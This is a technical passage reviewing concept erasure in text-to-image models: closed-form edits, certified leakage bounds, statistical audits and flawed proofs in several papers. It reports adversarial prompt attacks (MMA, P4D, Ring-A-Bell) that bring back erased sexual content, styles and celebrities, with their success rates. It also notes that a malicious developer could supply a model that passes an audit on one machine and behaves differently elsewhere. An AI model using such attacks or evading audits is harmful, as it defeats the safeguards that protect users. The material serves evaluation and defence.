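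Rounding also weakens the claim made for PURE, a rare edit whose claim about the layer covers every input. PURE removes some directions from the keys and values completely, but rounding the stored entries will usually restore a small component along them. This component should stay small for typed prompts, since the text encoder limits the length of its vectors, but an attacker who supplies embeddings directly can amplify it by using a very long one. The claim therefore needs a limit on the embedding's length to hold after rounding.

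For most edits, rounding is still a smaller problem than it is for a certified classifier. Keys and values have no boundary at which a tiny error flips the result, so a small error in the weights normally causes a small error in the output. The list of embeddings is also finite, so a developer can load the stored weights on the machine that will run them and measure the residual for each one. Nobody can check every picture in a certified region this way.

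Outsiders who rely on this check must trust the developer to be honest. The argument of Szász and colleagues implies that a malicious developer could supply a model that passes the check on an auditor's computer and behaves differently on another. A platform that accepts edited models from strangers would have to repeat the measurements on its own hardware, and the measurements would still cover only the listed embeddings.

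### Whether certificates are worth having

*Position* argues that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". Its example is a classifier that ignores the picture and returns the same label with a probability of 0.75. At σ = 0.5, smoothing certifies a radius of about 0.34 around every picture, although the label carries no information. Real classifiers are better than this, but their certificates still do not show whether the label is right or whether someone has altered the picture.

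*Position* warns more broadly that a company may take the word "certified" as proof of safety and neglect other protections, even though the certified radius is often too small to rule out changes that a person would not notice. It accepts the reply that a partial improvement is still an improvement, but predicts that the harm from misleading presentation will outweigh the benefit.

Mangal and colleagues had argued for certificates two years earlier. They concede that limiting the attacker to small changes is unrealistic and that companies have not widely adopted certified defences, but they still treat stability under small changes as a minimum requirement for critical uses. A classifier that changes its answer because of an invisible disturbance is relying on something unrelated to the object in the picture.

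They also see no workable replacement for distance. Nobody has formally defined when two pictures mean the same thing, and if a second neural network judged this, an attacker could try to fool both networks at once.

The strongest argument for certified defences is that a proof ends the cycle of attack and patch, because it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. If pictures from different classes are always at least 2ε apart, the share of pictures that a classifier labels correctly and certifies out to ε is a lower bound on its accuracy against any attacker who stays within ε. Accuracy measured against known attacks gives no such bound, as the broken defences of 2018 showed.

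The two sides agree about what the theorems prove but disagree about how much weight to give attackers who ignore the limit on the size of changes. The Shadow Attack supports the sceptics on this point. Proofs have ended the cycle of attack and defence inside the certified region, apart from rounding errors, and attackers have moved outside it. Certificates are therefore most useful where something other than the classifier keeps the attacker's changes small. If an attacker can submit any picture, certification needs to be one protection among several.

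These arguments support closed-form edits less than they support certified classifiers. For an edit, the equivalent minimum requirement would be that a listed prompt, and prompts with nearby embeddings, no longer produce the target. An exact equation does not establish this even for the listed prompt, as the "golf sphere" images showed. An edit also does not end the cycle of attack and patch, since each of RECE's repairs usually leaves another embedding that restores the old output.

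Even the classifier that ignores its input has a certificate covering its final decision across a whole region of pictures, whereas an edit's equation covers an intermediate result at a single point. To defend an edited model the way Mangal and colleagues defend classifiers, a developer would first need a guarantee about the generated images that holds across a region around a prompt.

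## A statistical bound on leakage from edited models

*Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Mansi, Marzari and Leofante, September 2026) proposes a guarantee about generated images. It gives an upper bound on the average leakage over a region of embeddings around prompts for the target concept. To calculate the bound, software generates thousands of images, counts how many show the target, and adds allowances for error. The proof does not use the edit's equations.

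### Attack success depends on effort

Mansi and colleagues first tested how much an attack's success rate depends on how many queries the attacker can make. They used SD-Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion that needs only a few steps per image, and erased sexual content from it with three methods. One of these, TraSCE, steers the image during generation and leaves the weights alone. The team attacked each resulting version with MMA, P4D and Ring-A-Bell, five times for each query budget.

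| Method | Success with 100 queries (%) | Success with 10,000 queries (%) | Top of the range at 10,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| UCE | 0 | 65 | 80 |
| TraSCE | 0 | 60 | 80 |

The rates were still rising at 10,000 queries, so the experiment does not show where they would level off.

A rough calculation shows how a small test can miss this much. Suppose each query has the same independent chance of success, and an attack succeeds if any of its queries does. A 65% success rate after 10,000 queries then requires a chance of about 1 in 9,500 per query. An attacker who stopped after 100 queries would succeed about 1% of the time.

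Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test without failures should change a reader's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful answers at a rate of either 1% or 0.5%. If 520 independent prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur adds that the measured rate depends on the attack, the scoring rule and the tester's sampling method as well as on the model.

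### The region and the two classifiers

The certificate replaces the list of attack prompts with a region of embeddings. Let x be the embedding of a prompt that contains the target concept, and let the columns of U be directions related to that concept. The region consists of all embeddings

x + Uα with ‖α‖ ≤ r

where r sets its size. The certificate bounds the probability of leakage when the embedding comes from a chosen distribution over this region and the image starts from random noise.

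In the experiments, U has a single column. To find it, the researchers trained a logistic regression classifier (a probe) to separate prompts that contain the concept from neutral ones. The probe's weight vector gives the direction. For each concept, they took 600 test prompts and moved each embedding along this direction by random distances (steering). The sampled region therefore consists of 600 line segments in a space with more than 50,000 dimensions.

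One classifier checks whether a steered embedding still contains the concept. If it detects the concept, the edited model generates an image from the embedding, and a second classifier checks the image. Both are logistic regressions. The first takes the average of the prompt's vectors as input, and the second takes CLIP's representation of the image.

The random distances cluster around the point where the first classifier changes its answer, so many steered embeddings probably express the concept more weakly than the original prompts do. An attacker has no reason to stay near that point.

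### Adding up the errors

Let p₁ be the probability that steering loses the concept, and p₂ the probability that the image shows the concept when steering has kept it. Then

P(leak) = p₁ · P(leak if steering fails) + (1 − p₁) · p₂ ≤ p₁ + p₂

The inequality treats every failed steering attempt as a leak, which is cautious.

The software has to estimate both probabilities from samples. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. If n independent results all lie between 0 and 1, the chance that their average falls short of its expected value by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). To keep this chance at or below δ, the test needs

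n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For text, Mansi and colleagues chose ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.001, which requires 138,156 samples. For images, they chose ε = 0.015 and δ = 0.004, which requires 12,270 samples.

The classifiers also make mistakes. If a classifier is wrong with probability e, the measured rate differs from the true rate by at most e. The theorem therefore adds each classifier's measured error rate, plus a margin because that error rate is also an estimate. The four values of δ add up to 0.01, so all four estimates hold simultaneously with at least 99% confidence.

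The paper's worked example applies the theorem to violence in the unedited SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL.

| Quantity | Measured rate | Sampling allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Steering loses the concept | 0.268 | 0.005 |
| Image shows violence | 0.158 | 0.015 |
| Errors of the embedding classifier | 0.134 | 0.005 |
| Errors of the image classifier | 0.137 | 0.015 |

The first two measured rates add up to 0.426, and the two error rates and four allowances add up to 0.311. With 99% confidence, the probability of a violent image is therefore at most 0.737.

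Little of that total comes from violent images, which the second classifier found only 15.8% of the time. If an edit stopped the model from ever drawing violence and nothing else changed, the bound would still be 0.579. The paper reports an average bound of 0.168 for Ablating Concepts on this model, over three categories of unsafe content that include violence. With that average, the bound for violence could be at most 0.504, even if the other two were zero. Some of the other terms must therefore have been much smaller in that test than in the worked example.

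### The bounds for UCE

The table compares UCE's certified bounds with the highest average success rate of any attack in the same test. The figures are averages over ten artistic styles, three kinds of unsafe content (hate, sexual content and violence) and ten celebrities. The researchers could not run P4D on SDXL-Turbo, because that model has two text encoders.

| Model | Concepts | Certified bound (%) | Strongest attack (%) |
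|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | Styles | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| SD-Turbo | Unsafe content | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| SD-Turbo | Celebrities | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| SDXL-Turbo | Styles | 25.9 | 20.4 |
| SDXL-Turbo | Unsafe content | 30.9 | 30.8 |
| SDXL-Turbo | Celebrities | 50.8 | 31.2 |

UCE's algebra cannot supply these bounds, which range from 5% to 51% across the six rows even though the theorem about UCE's loss is the same in all of them. The bounds also concern images and cover embeddings that nobody wrote into the equations. However, they do not depend on the edit being closed-form, since the sampling procedure would be the same for a fine-tuned model. A certificate takes about 25 minutes on one data-centre graphics card, compared with about 20 seconds for a UCE edit.

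The two lowest bounds, 5.1% for styles and 5.3% for celebrities, are hard to reconcile with the theorem. The four sampling allowances add 4 percentage points, so a bound of 5.1% leaves 1.1 points for failed steering, leaked images and the errors of both classifiers. The paper reports classifier accuracies of 94.2% and 93.1% on SD-Turbo, so their errors total 12.7 points. Unless the classifiers for styles and celebrities were far more accurate than that, the theorem cannot produce either bound.

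### An average over chosen embeddings

*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness from probabilistic robustness. Adversarial robustness is a worst-case property that depends on whether any input in a region makes the model fail, while probabilistic robustness depends on how often a random input from that region does.

Mansi and colleagues' theorem bounds the average leakage over the region, although they write that the bound holds uniformly. A bound of 5% would allow every embedding to leak 5% of the time, or a twentieth of the embeddings to leak every time. Under a continuous distribution, any single embedding has probability zero, so it could leak every time without affecting the average.

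An invertible UCE edit always has an embedding that undoes it, as the discussion of RECE showed. That embedding is consistent with the certificate, which does not rule out individual embeddings, and it almost certainly lies off the 600 line segments anyway.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, prove how the two properties are related for classifiers:

worst-case robustness ≤ robustness under the least favourable distribution ≤ robustness under a chosen distribution

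The first two are equal if the permitted distributions include those that put all their weight on one input. Wang and colleagues warn that a badly chosen distribution can make a model look safer than it is. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on random perturbations improved probabilistic robustness but left worst-case robustness near zero.

Randomized smoothing also uses random samples, but its theorem extends the result to every image within the certified radius. The leakage certificate has no comparable theorem. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) defines robust unlearning with a condition that covers all prompts, which is closer to the every-prompt claim.

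Zhao considers averages more practical than worst cases when nobody is attacking the model. An average would suit ordinary users of an edited image model if it were taken over inputs similar to the prompts they type, but it is not clear that random steps along one direction resemble those prompts. Zhao also lists a 2024 study that applied a version of Hoeffding's inequality to text-to-image models. That study randomly changed characters in the prompt, which at least produces text that a user could enter.

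A bound on one draw also gives little protection against someone who samples repeatedly. *Leak@k* (2025) raises this problem for language models, where leakage grows as a user samples more answers. If each draw independently had a 5.1% chance of leaking, 20 draws would produce at least one leak 65% of the time.

### Steered copies of 600 prompts

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent results, but the test reuses the same 600 prompts for each concept. The software makes about 230 steered copies of each prompt to get 138,156 text samples, and generates about 20 images per prompt to get 12,270 images. Mansi and colleagues argue that reusing prompts is valid because every copy has a new random distance and every image has new random noise.

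Their argument supports a claim about those 600 prompts, because once the prompts are fixed, the copies are independent and the inequality bounds the average leakage around them. It does not support a claim about other prompts for the same concept. For example, if a tenth of all possible prompts for a style always leaked, wherever steering moved them, and the rest never did, one copy would show whether a prompt leaks, and the other 229 would add no information.

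To make a claim about new prompts, we can average the copies of each prompt and apply the inequality to the 600 averages. This raises the sampling allowances from 0.005 to 0.076 and from 0.015 to 0.068. UCE's bound for styles would rise from 5.1% to about 30%.

There may be fewer than 600 independent prompts, because the researchers produced those for styles and celebrities by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 paraphrase a limited set of template sentences. *Calibrate What You SHIP* (2026), which controls the risk of releasing a faulty image when a system chooses among several candidates, more cautiously counts everything generated for one prompt as one observation.

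### Attacks that exceeded the bound

The paper compares bounds and attacks in 36 cases, one for each combination of two models, six erasure methods and three groups of concepts. In four cases, an attack's success rate exceeded the certified bound. Three of these used MACE and one used CoGFD, which erases combinations of concepts. For example, the P4D attack succeeded 50.2% of the time against styles erased from SD-Turbo with MACE, where the bound was 42.7%.

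These results do not contradict the theorem. The attack prompts can lie outside the sampled region, and many are nonsense. One P4D prompt for the Japanese ukiyo-e style contains "kimono" and "wasabi" among fragments of unrelated words. Attack prompts are also selected for success, so their success rate could exceed the region's average even if they all lay inside it.

Mansi and colleagues attribute the four cases to prompts with no clear meaning, which they consider unrealistic. They suggest training the probe on such prompts. But attackers can type nonsense too, and UCE's 65% in the query experiment came from automated searches of this kind. (That figure is also above UCE's bound of 49.2%, but it covers sexual content alone, while the bound averages three categories.)

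In the other 32 cases the bound was higher than every attack's success rate, and the paper treats the difference as leakage that the attacks missed. This does not follow, because large allowances can also make an upper bound high. After one method erased celebrities from SD-Turbo, the bound was 65.2% and the strongest attack succeeded 13.3% of the time. The true average could be anywhere up to 65.2%. The bound is therefore informative only when it is low and the calculation is sound.

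### Other audits and certificates

Showing that an edit has failed requires a lower limit on leakage. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (Zhu, 2026), published two months later, gives both lower and upper limits. Zhu generated 1,500 images from each edited version of Stable Diffusion 1.4, using four explicit prompts such as "a photo of a nude person", and counted those in which NudeNet detected nudity. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact formula for proportions, then gives the range of leakage rates compatible with the count at 95% confidence.

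UCE leaked in 16.4% of images, so its true rate for these prompts is at least 14.6%. RECE leaked in 1.4%, with a lower limit of 0.9%.

These limits don't account for the detector's mistakes, so they describe only what NudeNet flags. A second detector raised UCE's lower limit to 18.2%, and a third flagged between 29% and 99% of images where NudeNet flagged between 0.8% and 18%. All three ranked the methods in the same order. The limits also depend on the prompts, and UCE's lower limit fell to 8.0% on 931 sexual prompts from I2P.

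Zhu also measured how strongly an optimiser has to push the model during generation before nudity appears. In theory, the smallest sufficient push equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the model would produce nudity without one. The estimates were 3.9 for UCE, which leaked the most, 75.5 for ESD, and 224.5 for RECE, which leaked the least. In all 18 comparisons between two methods applied to the same concept, the method with the higher estimate leaked less.

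The estimates cannot be read as probabilities. An estimate of 224.5 would mean one leak in about 10⁹⁷ images, while RECE leaked in 1.4%. Zhu relies only on the ranking and warns that a high value does not certify safety, because the optimiser may have missed an easier way to cause a leak. Some models with high values also remained vulnerable to text attacks.

Zhu also used the audit to repair the model, converting the leaked images back into embeddings and erasing those with a further closed-form edit. UCE's leakage fell from 16.2% to zero in 1,500 images from new random starts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.25%. Erasing the same number of random directions instead left leakage at 1.4%. Erasing a single adversarial embedding, computed much as in one round of RECE, raised it to 87.2%.

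Researchers had earlier used the same kind of limit for language models. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) sampled many answers to one prompt and calculated an upper limit on the probability that the next answer would leak. Each limit covers only the prompt that was sampled. They found that models that seemed to have unlearned something when tested only on their most likely answer often leaked it in sampled answers.

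Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, certify a whole generation procedure instead. A guardrail model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, checks each statement as the language model writes it, and the software goes back and rewrites high-risk statements. Kang and colleagues use a set of calibration prompts to calculate an upper bound on the risk that holds with a chosen confidence. They define risk by the guardrail's score, so harmful text that the guardrail classifies as safe does not count toward it. Mansi and colleagues include a term for such errors.

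### Certified data removal

The phrase "certified removal" already had a different meaning in machine learning. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, use it for a guarantee about training data. Let A be a training algorithm that involves some randomness, D its dataset, and M a procedure that removes one item x from the trained model. The removal is certified at level ε if, for every dataset D, every item x in it and every set T of possible models,

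e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D without x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

With ε = 0.1, the two probabilities differ by at most about 11%, so someone who inspects the model can learn very little about whether x was ever in the training data.

For linear models, Guo and colleagues remove an item with one step of Newton's method:

w′ = w + H⁻¹Δ

Here Δ is the item's contribution to the gradient of the training loss, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the remaining data. This edit is also closed-form. It gives exactly the weights that retraining would give for least-squares regression, but leaves a small error for logistic regression, which the developer hides by adding a random term to the loss during the original training.

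This guarantee compares the edited model with a retrained model, which may still generate the target concept. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model trained without any copyrighted image of Spiderman. It could still draw something that resembles him, because generative models combine what they have learned from other data. The paper therefore distinguishes removing the influence of training data from suppressing outputs.

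UCE and the later concept edits try to suppress concepts. Even zero leakage would not show that the original pictures no longer influence the weights. A leakage bound concerns whether the model can still produce a person's face, so it does not guarantee removal to someone who wants their photographs taken out of the model.

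## What a guarantee over all prompts would cost other concepts

The leakage certificate bounds an average over chosen embeddings, which is much weaker than the claim about every prompt. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (September 2026), Yian Wang and three colleagues argue that any method that removes a concept from every prompt must also damage related concepts, and that the damage grows with the overlap between the concepts inside the model. Their experiments show such a trade-off in most current methods. Their proof does not establish that the trade-off is unavoidable, because one step does not follow from the stated assumptions.

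### The definition and the bound

An edited model achieves ε-robust unlearning if, for every prompt, the probability that the image shows the target is at most ε. Setting ε = 0 gives the every-prompt claim. The condition also covers prompts that never name the target. If the target is a horse, for example, it covers "a jockey at the racetrack", which can produce one.

Yian Wang and colleagues define overlap using the output of one cross-attention layer at one generation step, averaged over the image to give one activation vector per prompt. A concept's region contains the vectors of all prompts whose images show that concept, widened by a radius ρ. The overlap κ is the fraction of the target region's volume that also lies in the region of some other concept.

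They measure damage by γ, a limit on how far the edit moves the activation vectors of non-target prompts on average. The theorem states that

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

where L is a smoothness constant. If κ is above zero, perfect erasure (ε = 0) and perfect preservation (γ = 0) cannot both hold.

### How the proof works

The first assumption is that generation is smooth. If two activation vectors are a distance d apart, the probability of generating a given concept differs by at most Ld, for some constant L, even when one vector comes from the original model and the other from the edited one. If a prompt always produced a horse before the edit and does so with probability at most ε afterward, its activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L.

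The second assumption is that the edit moves every activation in the target's region by at least some distance Δ. For prompts that always produced the target, this follows from the first assumption, with Δ = (1 − ε)/L.

For other concepts, the proof assumes that at least a share κ of the non-target prompts have activations in the overlap, and that the edit also moves those activations by at least Δ. Multiplying κ by Δ gives the bound.

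To estimate κ, the researchers ran 50 prompts per concept through Stable Diffusion 1.4 and counted how many of the target's vectors lay close to a vector from a related concept. The result was 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles. For L, they compared pairs of prompts and found that the probability never changed by more than 0.174 per unit of distance. With ε = 0.05, the bound is

- horse: 0.81 × 0.95 / 0.174 ≈ 4.4
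- castle: 0.27 × 0.95 / 0.174 ≈ 1.5

For comparison, when the fine-tuning method TRUST erased horses, it moved the activations of horse prompts by 15.8 on average, those of related animals by 8.8 and those of unrelated concepts by 3.1.

A large movement may do little damage to a picture, because smoothness only limits how much a small movement can change the picture. When castles were the target, ESD moved the activations of related buildings further than STEREO, another fine-tuning method (128 against 76, measured at a different layer), but ESD kept 83% of those buildings recognisable and STEREO kept only 32%. The theorem therefore gives no lower limit on visible damage, which can only be measured by testing images.

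### The test of thirteen methods

Yian Wang and colleagues applied thirteen methods to five targets (dog, bear, horse, cat and castle), using four kinds of prompt for each. Direct prompts name the target. Indirect prompts don't name it but use words that often appear with it in image captions, such as "saddle" or "moat". Neighbour prompts name related concepts, and the fourth kind names unrelated ones such as cactus and jellyfish. A CLIP classifier gave each image one of 65 labels.

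The table shows averages in per cent for six of the methods. The last two columns are relative to the original model. SEOT and SLD intervene during generation without changing the weights, while AdvUnlearn and STEREO fine-tune the model against adversarial inputs.

| Method | Direct requests erased | Indirect prompts that leak | Neighbours kept | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 58.7 | 100 | 100 |
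| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 | 70.8 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 | 89.2 |

(STEREO's separate results for the five targets average 98.5% for direct requests, slightly below the 99.8% in the paper's summary.)

None of the thirteen methods erased more than 90% of direct requests while keeping more than 80% of neighbours, on average. But STEREO lost far more neighbours than its erasure on this test can justify. RECE and SLD both leaked less and kept about three times as many. STEREO may resist stronger attacks better, but these prompts don't test that.

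Of the thirteen methods, UCE kept the most neighbouring concepts intact, although the researchers gave it no concepts to preserve. Its leakage averaged 10.5% across the five targets, but the standard deviation was 23.4 points, which is possible only if nearly all the leakage came from one target, at about 52%. RECE leaked less but damaged neighbouring concepts more, perhaps partly because it ran with weaker preservation settings.

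Saha and colleagues found the same ordering on their everyday objects. Erased objects came back less often after RECE than after UCE (23% against 30%), but recognition of all other concepts fell further, from 92% to 58% after RECE and to 67% after UCE. They also found a side effect that single-object accuracy scores would miss. When a prompt gave the erased object an attribute, as in "a wooden bench", that attribute appeared on a different object in 52% of images after UCE, up from 35% before.

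Overlap predicted some of the damage. STEREO kept 32% of the neighbours of castles, the target with the least overlap, but only 1.8% of the neighbours of dogs, the target with the most. A few methods did well on targets with little overlap. SEOT, for example, erased castles in 98% of direct requests and kept 98% of their neighbours. In a second experiment with four methods and five more targets, however, the average share of neighbours kept fell only from 65.0% for snakes (κ = 0.37) to 58.8% for cars (κ = 0.83). The choice of method mattered much more, as the share kept for cars ranged from 16% to 79%.

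All these targets are objects or animals. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports a trade-off between erasure and preservation for celebrities, artistic styles and branded characters as well. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that erasing one concept affected only a few others, which supports the idea that damage is mostly local. But two concepts, "bell cote" and "oboe", were damaged whichever concept was erased.

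### Neighbours that are part of the target

Some of the trade-off comes from the choice of neighbours. The list for horses includes mares, stallions and foals, which are horses. Mares alone give an overlap of 0.78, close to the 0.81 for the whole list, while donkeys alone give 0.41. The five neighbours of "dog" (puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever) are all dogs.

A model that never produces a dog cannot produce a labrador. STEREO's 1.8% for dogs is therefore close to what erasure requires under the paper's own definition of robust unlearning. Saha and colleagues take the opposite approach and count subtypes as part of what an edit should erase. The test can also count the dog as erased when an edited model generates a labrador for the prompt "a dog", because the single-label classifier can label the picture "labrador".

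The conflict is real for donkeys and zebras, which a developer could reasonably want to keep after erasing horses. For subtypes of horse, the developer first has to decide what the target includes, because that determines whether losing them counts as damage.

### Where the proof falls short

An edited model could treat every prompt that could produce a horse as the matching donkey prompt, and handle all other prompts as before. If donkey prompts never produce horses, and only prompts without horses count as non-target, then ε is zero and no non-target activation moves. Both stated assumptions hold if generation was smooth in the original model. The overlap can still be well above zero, because the widened regions include vectors that are merely close, and the theorem then implies that such a model cannot exist.

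The faulty step is the claim that the edit must move a donkey prompt's activation because a horse prompt's activation is nearby. The paper justifies this by the "continuity of the displacement field", which neither assumption guarantees. Smoothness alone implies only that an activation within ρ of one that always produced a horse must move by at least (1 − ε)/L − ρ. For a prompt that never produced horses, this bound is zero or less, so it doesn't require the activation to move. Extending the second assumption to neighbours therefore assumes the conclusion that the proof was meant to reach.

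Building the donkey model would require recognising every prompt that could produce a horse, which no current method can do. But the theorem is meant to apply to any mechanism, so the example counts against it. A narrower theorem about edits that must move nearby activations together might still hold. The linear edits would be natural candidates, since they treat similar embeddings similarly.

The assumption about how many prompts fall in the overlap is also doubtful. The proof requires a share of the non-target prompts, but κ is a share of the target's region. The classifier's list contains 64 concepts besides "horse", of which seven are neighbours of "horse". If only those seven overlap with horses, at most 11% of non-target prompts can fall in the overlap, even though κ is 0.81. The bound for horses then drops from 4.4 to about 0.6.

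The measured values of the overlap κ and the constant L are also uncertain. Across six layers, the estimated overlap for castles ranged from 0 to 0.39, and at an earlier generation step it was 0.77. The ranking of the five targets was fairly stable, so κ may still help a developer predict which concepts will be hard to erase cleanly. The value of L, 0.174, is the largest ratio found in a sample of prompts on the unedited model. An untested pair could have a higher ratio, which would weaken the bound. The proof also needs L to hold between the original and edited models, which this sample did not test.

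As a further check, Yian Wang and colleagues calculated the value of L at which the bound equals STEREO's measured damage. The values for all five targets fell between 0.0032 and 0.0035, and they took this agreement as a sign that STEREO operates at the bound. However, they measured the damage at one layer and the overlap at another. With the overlaps they report for the layer where they measured the damage, L ranges from about 0.0015 to 0.0050, so the agreement disappears.

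*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* proves a trade-off for the simpler problem of erasing a label from a vector. For every bit beyond H(X|A) that the edited vector keeps about the original, it leaks at least one bit about the label. In the earlier example of four texts, where H(X|A) is one bit, keeping 1.5 bits would leak at least half a bit. This result does not carry over to the images a model can generate.

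### SCORE's claimed guarantee

By contrast, Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025) claim in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that once SCORE, their fine-tuning method, has converged, no classifier can reliably find evidence of the erased concept in the model's images.

SCORE trains the image model against a discriminator, a second network that sees an image and guesses whether the prompt contained the concept. Let C be 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't, and let X be the image. Training aims for

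P(X | C = 1) = P(X | C = 0)

If the two distributions are equal, X contains no information about C, and no classifier can predict C from X better than guessing. That part of the argument is correct, but it concerns the prompt's label. A model that drew a dog for every prompt would satisfy the equation.

The paper's next inference, that no adversarial prompt can recover the concept, does not follow because the equation compares averages over two groups of prompts. Suppose 1% of the prompts that don't mention dogs describe "a four-legged pet that barks" and always produce a dog, while prompts that do mention dogs produce a dog 1% of the time. The two groups can then have identical distributions of images, but an attacker who types the description gets a dog every time.

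The bound on leftover information is also wrong. Fu and colleagues state that the information is at most log(1/(1 − 2e)), where e is the error rate of the best possible discriminator, and that it vanishes as e approaches one half. But the formula grows as e approaches one half. At e = 0.49 it gives 3.9, although a yes/no label carries at most 0.69 in the same units. At e = 0, when the image reveals the label completely, it gives zero. The derivation uses Fano's inequality, a standard result linking error to uncertainty, in the wrong direction.

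If both labels are equally common, a correct upper bound on the information is 1 − 2e bits, where e is the error rate of the best possible discriminator. At e = 0.49, that is 0.02 bits. The network used in training may guess badly because it is weak, so its failure does not show that a better one would fail too.

More queries cannot make an adaptive attacker less likely to succeed, because the attacker can always ignore the extra answers. Another theorem nevertheless states that the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of queries.

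SCORE's test results are better than its proofs. Adversarial rewordings succeeded 2.3% of the time against SCORE and 25.7% against MACE. But Fu and colleagues acknowledge that new paraphrases may still bring out traces of an erased concept, which is hard to reconcile with the guarantee.

Full independence could also harm other concepts more than erasure requires. If prompts about dogs mention parks more often than other prompts do, the edited model must not draw parks more often for the dog prompts, since a discriminator could use the parks to predict whether a prompt was about dogs.

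### Exact erasure and exact preservation together

Double projection can satisfy both its erasure and preservation equations even when the concepts overlap heavily. This is consistent with the trade-off because the equations cover only the listed embeddings.

Preserving a subtype of an erased concept can make it impossible to guarantee that no prompt produces that concept. Suppose a developer erases "horse" and preserves "mare". If the preservation equations covered every vector of a mare prompt, as well as the empty prompt, the edited model would draw the same mares as before. Since mares are horses, this would prove that a prompt still produces horses.

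For separate concepts, such as horses and donkeys, the edit can alter concepts that the developer didn't list for preservation. Suppose the embeddings of "horse", "donkey" and "zebra" all have length 1, "horse" and "donkey" have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and double projection erases "horse" while preserving "donkey". If the unlisted "zebra" has a similarity of 0.8 to both, it moves by 42% of the change intended for "horse". If its similarity to "horse" is still 0.8 but its similarity to "donkey" is only 0.6, it moves by 137%. ErasePro would move it by 80% in both cases, so protecting one neighbour can either reduce or increase the change to another.

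The main object tests of double projection do not measure how much a guarantee over all prompts would harm other concepts. The ten ImageNet classes that Zhang and colleagues used have little in common, and the English springer is the only dog among them, so the results give little evidence about what would happen to other spaniels. A harder test would erase "horse", preserve "donkey", and then measure how well the model still generates zebras and how often horses appear when a prompt mentions only a jockey and a racetrack.
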